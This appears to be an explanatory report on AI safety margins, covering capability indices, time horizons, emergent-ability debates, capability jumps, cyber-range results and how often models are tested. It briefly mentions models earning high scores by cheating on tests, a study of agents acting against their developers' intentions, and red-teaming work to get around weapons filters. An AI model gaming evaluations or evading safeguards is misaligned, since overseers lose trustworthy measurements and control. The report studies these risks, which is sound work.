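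Lewis criticizes the ECI's S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. These distances depend on the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well. For example, the step from 50 to 88 percent is the same size as the step from 88 to 98.2 percent on the ECI's curve. On the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, the second step would be about a fifth smaller than the first.

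Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would leave the broad picture of progress much the same. He is more concerned by the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Changes in the tests can also affect the intervals between scores, because researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in AI progress that year.

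A stricter version of the method would use only benchmarks with the same slope, so that each extra unit of ability multiplied a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Lewis accepts that this would give an interval scale, but only for answering benchmark questions. He calls it "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because a model with twice the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

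METR's time horizon at least has a natural unit, because it measures how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Lewis objects that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than the entire previous history of AI. Counting doublings instead of minutes avoids this absurd result, but whoever does so has chosen the scale to match an intuition about progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five index points, so the same progress could appear as a steep curve when charted in minutes and a nearly straight line when charted in index points.

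The objection weakens claims about the size of a margin more than it weakens the trigger. A developer can decide whether a model has passed Anthropic's checkpoint without equal units of capability, but needs them to claim that the checkpoint is halfway to danger or that two buffers are equally wide. Stating the margin in months only partly avoids the problem, because forecasting means extending a trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale may bend on another. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones or zones of capability instead of reducing them to one number. The companies' written thresholds already do something similar, putting stages of danger in order without specifying the distance between them.

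### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed two and a half years of experience with its policy and found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had passed it. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

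Anthropic used biology as its example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests of biological knowledge did not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

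Relying on an easier task makes this outcome likely. Once models pass that task, the developer needs a harder one that models still fail. If the developer has none, the zone extends from the last task that models passed to the danger threshold.

The same thing happened with automated AI research. That month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model had reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to clear earlier models, and the company asked 16 of its researchers whether it could do the job. They said it could not. The survey may be accurate, but outsiders have less reason to trust it than a test they could repeat.

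Some evaluators conclude that they are running out of tests that can show a model is below a threshold. Researchers can write harder tests, but the work increases with the length of the tasks. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, not counting the time to write the tasks. New models may already pass the test by the time it is ready. Threat simulations avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks but take months. A harder test also does not always restore the margin. Astra's 39 percent on the newer version of ExploitBench leaves room to measure later models, but a model that succeeds at more than a third of the tasks has not failed in the way a safety argument requires.

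### Treating doubt as a trigger

A developer can act before resolving the ambiguity by requiring safeguards whenever it cannot show that a model is below the threshold, so a saturated test leads to more protection.

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged these protections unnecessary for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but began preparing them because it expected that a model in the near future might need them. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but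 could not for Opus 4, so it turned the protections on. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the existing level, ASL-2.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. One of these limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

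The decision shows that an output margin can work without a precise measurement of danger if the safeguards are ready in time. Anthropic's were ready because it had started work on them before its tests became inconclusive. It also said that it could implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. A false alarm at that level meant some extra computation and blocked questions from legitimate users.

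Higher levels are harder to justify by uncertainty alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from governments. A company that cannot build a safeguard alone has to persuade others to act, and it has only weak evidence to offer them if it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its February 2026 rewrite, which separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

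## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps

A safety margin works only if models gain no more capability between two tests than the margin allows. If a model went from useless to dangerous at some task while its effective compute doubled, a developer that tested after every fourfold increase could miss the change. A margin in test scores can fail in the same way. If a developer set its trigger at 60 percent and the danger level at 80, and a model scored 5 percent at one test and 95 percent at the next, the developer would get no warning. Using easier tasks as triggers also depends on gradual progress, because they help only if models can do them some time before they can do the dangerous ones.

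A "jump" in capability can mean several things, which threaten different margins. An ability jumps with compute if the same training recipe, given slightly more compute, produces a model that can do something new. That would make a margin measured in compute ineffective. A jump between releases is a large difference in capability between one model and the next, whatever caused it. This is a problem for a developer that tests only finished models, even if capability grew smoothly during development. The score on a single test can also jump because of what the test rewards, even when the model has improved only slightly in general. That can use up a margin measured on that test while barely affecting other margins.

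### Abilities that appear with scale

The best-known case that capabilities jump as compute grows is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. It plots test scores against training compute for several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Most of the tests gave each model a few worked examples in its prompt and then a new problem to solve, with no further training. An ability counted as emergent if scores stayed at the level of guessing up to a certain scale and then rose well above that level. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, likens this pattern to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing.

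On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and LaMDA models until about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

These figures leave wide gaps, such as the factor of 30 between 10^22 and 3 × 10^23. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute differed by a factor of about 13. An ability that only the larger one had could have appeared abruptly, or it could have grown steadily over nearly two fourfold increases in compute. A developer testing at every fourfold increase would have missed an abrupt jump but probably caught steady growth.

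Wei and colleagues also noticed that on several tasks, as models got larger, their prediction error on the correct answers started to fall before their accuracy started to rise, so accuracy scores missed the improvement in the small models.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in capability came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose the answer to a sum is 4,218 and a model writes 4,217. Exact-match scoring gives the model no credit, just as if it had written nonsense, while a score that counts wrong digits gives it credit for being close.

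They tested the explanation in three ways. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of corrections needed, and the sudden rise became gradual. They then examined the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92 percent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Finally, they produced apparent emergence in image-processing models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy and exact match show sharp jumps, while the probabilities that models assign to the right tokens follow a smooth, predictable curve.

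A task with many steps has the same effect. If a model must get ten steps right, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, its chance of finishing is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The final score barely changes between the first two rows, even though the model improves by 20 percentage points. When the model improves by only nine points, from 90 to 99 percent, the final score rises from 35 to 90 percent.

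If each step of a task fails with a small probability q, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq). Halving q halves the exponent, so the new success rate is roughly the square root of the old one, however many steps there are. A model that finishes the task 1 percent of the time would finish about 10 percent of the time after its error rate halved, 32 percent after a second halving, and 56 percent after a third.

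Tests can easily miss the early growth of a capability. If a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, a tester who gives it ten attempts will see no successes about nine times out of ten. The tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Part of what looks like a jump may therefore be earlier growth that was too small for the test to detect.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing continuously. For a safety margin, whether the ability is called emergent matters less than whether the developer was recording the finer score before the coarser one jumped.

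### When every step has to succeed

Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that a jump in measured capability can come from the scoring, but in some dangerous tasks the outcome really is all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine of the ten stages of making a weapon still has no working weapon. For such tasks, exact match may be the right score, and smooth improvement at each stage can still cause a sudden increase in danger. A smoother measure, which gives partial credit, offers evaluators a chance to see that increase coming.

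How much warning a trigger gives depends on how quickly errors fall as compute grows. Suppose a developer treats 50 percent success on a complete attack as dangerous and sets its trigger at 10 percent. By the square-root rule, errors must fall by a factor of about 3.3 between the two. If errors halve with each fourfold increase in compute, the margin is about 11x in compute, more than the 4x interval Anthropic once used between tests. If errors halve with each doubling of compute, the margin is only 3.3x, and a model could cross it between tests.

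Attackers can also reduce the safety margin by retrying failed steps. If they can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, a model's reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, provided the two attempts fail independently. That raises success on the ten-step task from 35 to 90 percent with no improvement in the model. A person who corrects the model's mistakes has a similar effect. A developer that tests the model only without retries or human help would therefore overestimate its distance from the danger threshold.

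The steps in a task are rarely equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds at nine steps 99 percent of the time and at the tenth only 1 percent of the time. It completes the task about 1 percent of the time. If a later model succeeds at the hard step 90 percent of the time, it completes the task 82 percent of the time, although the average success rate across the ten steps has risen only from 89 to 98 percent. Because the average hides most of this change, a developer has to identify the hardest step and track it separately. This is the reasoning behind a bottleneck assessment, which works only if the hardest step itself improves gradually.

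### Forecasting a jump

Researchers have tried to predict when an ability will appear in future models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues asked whether models that perform no better than chance on a task could be used to predict when larger models would do better.

Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and the more examples it trains on, the smaller that scale is. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, recorded the scale at which the ability emerged for each amount, and fitted a curve. They then extended the curve back towards no fine-tuning data to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability. They checked the method on four standard tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, for which results from larger models were already known.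 In the best cases, they could predict emergence in models with up to four times as much compute.

A 4x forecast covers OpenAI's former 2x testing interval. It also covers Anthropic's former 4x interval, but leaves no room for installing safeguards, and it falls short of the 6x in Google's first framework. This comparison favors the forecast, because the companies measured effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, while the forecast is for larger models built by a similar recipe. At the growth rates in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, extra training compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by four in less than seven months, even without counting gains from post-training.

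The method also requires developers to know which ability to test and to have suitable examples for fine-tuning the model on it. A developer can collect thousands of school mathematics problems, but a large collection of worked steps towards a biological weapon would itself be dangerous.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed the scores of roughly 100 public models, which was cheaper than training new ones. They found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the differences between the models, and that model families varied mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves relating the underlying abilities to performance on harder tasks. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth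 curve that could be fitted using only weaker models. The researchers could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its results on simpler tests.

This forecasting method suits a margin measured in capability better than one measured in compute, because it predicts one set of test results from another. It has no fixed range like Snell's 4x, because how far ahead it can forecast depends on how far along the curve the available models are. If they all still score no better than guessing, many different curves fit their results equally well.

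A 2025 successor, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by Govind Pimpale and colleagues, compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. The method they chose predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then used that rating to predict its score on a particular test. It forecast that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81 percent by November 2025. The forecast was respectable, but it was for a popular test with a long record of scores from earlier models.

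Forecasts based on pretraining loss would also miss an ability that appeared during reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. The index had been rising by about 15 or 16 points a year. In the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it rose by roughly 8 points, or about six months of progress at the old rate. A developer that had left a margin of 8 points, expecting it to last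 until August, would have used it up in April.

To check whether the trend had changed, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its leading models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The 4.3 ratio depends almost entirely on the difference between two models, so it is better evidence of the size of one step than of a new rate of progress.

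Even the size of the step is approximate. Few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which left large error bars on its score, and another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the bend larger or smaller. To check whether its method produced an apparent break in the trend with every new model, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release using only the data available then. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. It concluded that the trajectory had bent upwards but did not know whether later models would continue the new trend.

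The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not settle the matter. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, equivalent to about five months of progress. The Opus 4.7 score shows that not every new Claude model jumped above the trend. It doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview.

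The cause of the bend mattered to Anthropic because one of its danger thresholds is the AI-assisted doubling of progress described earlier, and most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above two. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also concluded that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI, partly because interviews with the staff involved traced the identifiable gains to human research. It gave outside reviewers more detail about these advances but kept them secret from the public, and acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would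 take roughly ten times that effect, because research also needs compute.

If Anthropic is right about the cause, the jump to Mythos Preview is only weak evidence that capabilities emerge suddenly as compute grows, but it is still a jump between releases. A research advance can use up a capability margin as quickly as a larger training run can, and a count of training operations might reflect little of that advance.

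Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The clearest gain was in writing attacks that exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure of a gain in finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at it and companies were spending much more on the search.

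The apparent size of the jump depended heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83 percent. On a test of attacking part of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs used the same two bugs, but when Anthropic removed those bugs, it still did better than the earlier models.

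Some of the jump also occurred between versions of what the public knew as one model. Testers had used both an early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger version that partners received in April, and Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5. A developer that tests a model partway through development therefore needs some margin for the capability the model will gain before release.

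### From no successes to every run

The sharpest recent change in a single test came in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. This cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

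AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately administered corporate, management and research networks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

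| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models began on a computer with access to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to take administrative control of the research network by recovering a scrambled form of its administrator's password, and they received no further help. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

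Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. However, AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

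These conditions limit what the test shows about attacks on real companies, but they do less to explain the difference between the models. Sol failed even though a misconfigured router might have made the range easier than AISI intended.

The true size of the change is still uncertain. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 76 percent. Ten failures in ten attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. A rise from 26 to 76 percent would still be large, but it would not be a jump from no ability to complete mastery.

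Tests of separate skills support the idea that the scoring magnified the difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compared Astra with Sol on short challenges. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol succeeded 94 percent and 85 percent of the time. On evading detection they were almost level, at 52 and 51 percent. If an attack needed 20 consecutive steps, each as hard as the challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, Sol would have about a 4 percent chance of finishing, while Astra would nearly always finish. Astra's weakness at evasion would also have mattered little on an unmonitored network.

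Compounding is probably not the whole explanation. Zero Energy required the models to invent techniques, and the short challenges on which Sol scored 85 or 94 percent may not have tested that ability. If inventing a technique was the hardest step, Sol could have nearly matched Astra on every other step and still failed every run. Irregular also found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

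The pass-or-fail result on Zero Energy came too late to serve as a trigger for a safety margin, because Sol's score did not show how close the next models were to succeeding. AISI scored its earlier ranges by the number of steps a model completed, which can reveal progress before the first full success. This is harder on a range with no planted route, because there is no fixed list of steps to count. Once models succeed, evaluators can compare their time and cost instead. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, but the later one cost less than half as much and took about a third of the time.

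## How often a model must be tested

If tests are too far apart, a model can cross an entire safety margin between them, even when its capability grows smoothly. The faster a developer's models improve, the more often it needs to test them.

Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t, so a K-fold increase takes

interval in years = ln K ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula turns a rule such as Anthropic's old 4x trigger into a date.

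The margin has to cover the time between tests (T), the time a round of testing takes (d) and the time needed to install safeguards (s), all in years. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a round of testing begins. T goes by before the next round starts, d before anyone sees the results, and s before the safeguards work. If training continues throughout,

margin ≥ g^(T + d + s)

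Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows 9x in an ordinary year and 81x in a year of doubled progress. Neither rate is a measurement, but both can be used for sample calculations. A 4x testing interval lasts 7.6 months at the slower rate and 3.8 months at the faster one. Doubling the rate of progress squares the margin needed over a fixed period. A developer that tests every six months, spends a month on each round and needs three more months for safeguards therefore needs a margin of about 6x at the slower rate and about 39x at the faster one.

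A developer has to choose its safety margin before it knows the growth rate. If it allows for 9x growth and growth is actually 81x, the margin runs out in five months, a month before the next test.

Testing each time effective compute grows by a fixed multiple, K, gives some protection, because tests come sooner when progress speeds up. The margin is then K × g^(d + s). With K = 4 and the same four months for testing and safeguards, it rises only from about 8x at the slower growth rate to about 17x at the faster one. Even with continuous testing, those four months would require margins of about 2x and more than 4x, respectively.

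At 81x a year, cutting a month from the testing, the safeguards or the gap between rounds shrinks the margin by the same factor, about 1.4. Pausing training as soon as the results arrive removes s from the exponent, which would reduce the 39x margin to about 13x.

### Growth in time horizons

The same arithmetic works for a margin in capability if the measure grows by a steady multiple, as METR's time horizon roughly has. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, after timing people with relevant expertise on the tasks. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that the best public models had a horizon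 of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. It can rise 3.2-fold in a six-month gap between tests, compared with 1.8-fold at the old rate, and 6.9-fold over the ten months of the earlier example. If the danger threshold were 160-hour tasks, the illustrative working month used earlier, the trigger could be no higher than about 23 hours to leave those ten months, and the best public models have already passed that level. At the old rate, the trigger could have been set at 59 hours.

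The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. The trend is therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for judging how close it is to danger.

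Measurements near the top of a test's range are even less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older set of tasks.

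Also, equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost steadily. Today's leading models have horizons well above 30 minutes, but some of the growth recorded while earlier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect the scale more than improvement in the models.

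Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A schedule based on METR's trend may therefore call for more testing than necessary for dangers that depend on messy, open-ended work. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, much as it checks METR's tasks.

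### Whether progress has sped up

A schedule based on past growth will be too slow if growth is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data.

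Progress on the first three measures sped up compared with a single straight trend since 2023. Two lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted any one measure about as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models to compare against. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. Laboratory advice for novices is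 plausibly one such area.

The most detailed evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

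The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models, so an outsider who watched only public releases would have set a slower testing schedule.

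Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The margin varies widely across METR's range. The table uses Anthropic's illustrative 9x a year as the normal rate and rests on the assumption that a speed-up on the index means the same speed-up in effective compute. The last column uses the ten-month cycle from the earlier example.

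| Rate of progress compared with normal | Growth in effective compute per year | How long a 4x interval lasts | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9x | 7.6 months | 6x |
| 1.3 | 17x | 5.8 months | 11x |
| 2 | 81x | 3.8 months | 39x |
| 3 | 729x | 2.5 months | About 240x |

No company could sensibly adopt a 240x margin, because it would be triggered by models far too weak to be dangerous. At that rate, a developer would have to test more often.

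### What can be tested, and when

A developer can test a model before it is finished by using checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during pretraining. A pretraining checkpoint can answer factual questions if the prompt contains a few solved examples, but it has not yet learned to follow instructions reliably or carry out long tasks. Tests of biological knowledge are therefore more informative at this stage than tests of hacking.

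An unfinished model's test score is a lower limit on what the finished model can do. If a saved copy passes a test for a dangerous ability, someone could already steal weights that have that ability. The finished model may pass even if the saved copy fails, because the remaining pretraining and all of the post-training can make it more capable. Developers also usually make smaller updates to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss further. A copy saved halfway through a long run therefore tends to do worse than a model from a shorter, completed run that used the same compute.

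Testing during reinforcement learning can reveal abilities that pretraining loss would not. By this stage a model can use tools and work through a task in many steps, so testers can run the same kind of evaluation they plan for the finished model. Scores from successive copies of the model also show how quickly its safety margin is shrinking, which a single test at the end cannot show.

The next opportunity to test a model comes before employees start using it. Theft of the weights and automated AI research can both cause harm without any public release, so a test just before release would come too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against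 their developers' intentions. The study covered 16 February to 16 March, so it could not include any model that the companies began using later.

Tests before release can include the safeguards customers will have. The developer has to test again after release to catch capability gains from new tools, better prompts and further fine-tuning. Anthropic's old three-month rule was meant to catch these gains.

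### How long testing and safeguards take

Tests vary widely in how long they take. Anthropic found question-and-answer sets relatively easy to design and quick to run, but not always a good guide to real risk. Tests in which a model works by itself need realistic and secure environments, which take a lot of engineering. Trials comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine are slower still. Anthropic suggested using quick tests to decide when to begin the slow ones. This reduces T with little extra work, but once a quick test gives a worrying result, the developer still has to wait for the full round.

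METR's time-horizon test, which is fully automated in principle, typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR first sets up access to the model and tries different supporting software on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, around 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Reviewers then check for high scores that the model got by cheating, and correct them.

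METR also lacks the staff to test every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no published time horizon. It had never promised complete coverage, but anyone relying on its chart for warnings would have had no measurement for these three leading models.

Laboratory trials are the slowest tests. During a nine-month trial, effective compute would grow about 5x at a rate of 9x a year, and 27x at a rate of 81x a year. Anthropic has said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A finding that the older model helped novices can still be useful, because a newer model can probably help them at least as much, but a reassuring result is only weak evidence about the newer model.

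The three months allowed for safeguards in the earlier example may not be enough. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to develop protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Delaying a release keeps the model from customers but does not protect the weights from theft or limit what employees do with the model.

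Research on new protections takes longer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Even so, the work took seven and a half months, and it produced a better way of testing safeguards rather than a new safeguard. If s were that long in the earlier example, the margin would rise to about 14x at the slower rate and about 200x at the faster one.

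### Current schedules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every public model and any internal model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either by automating research or by acting on aims its developers did not intend. At a minimum, the internal models covered include any that do large-scale research entirely by themselves.

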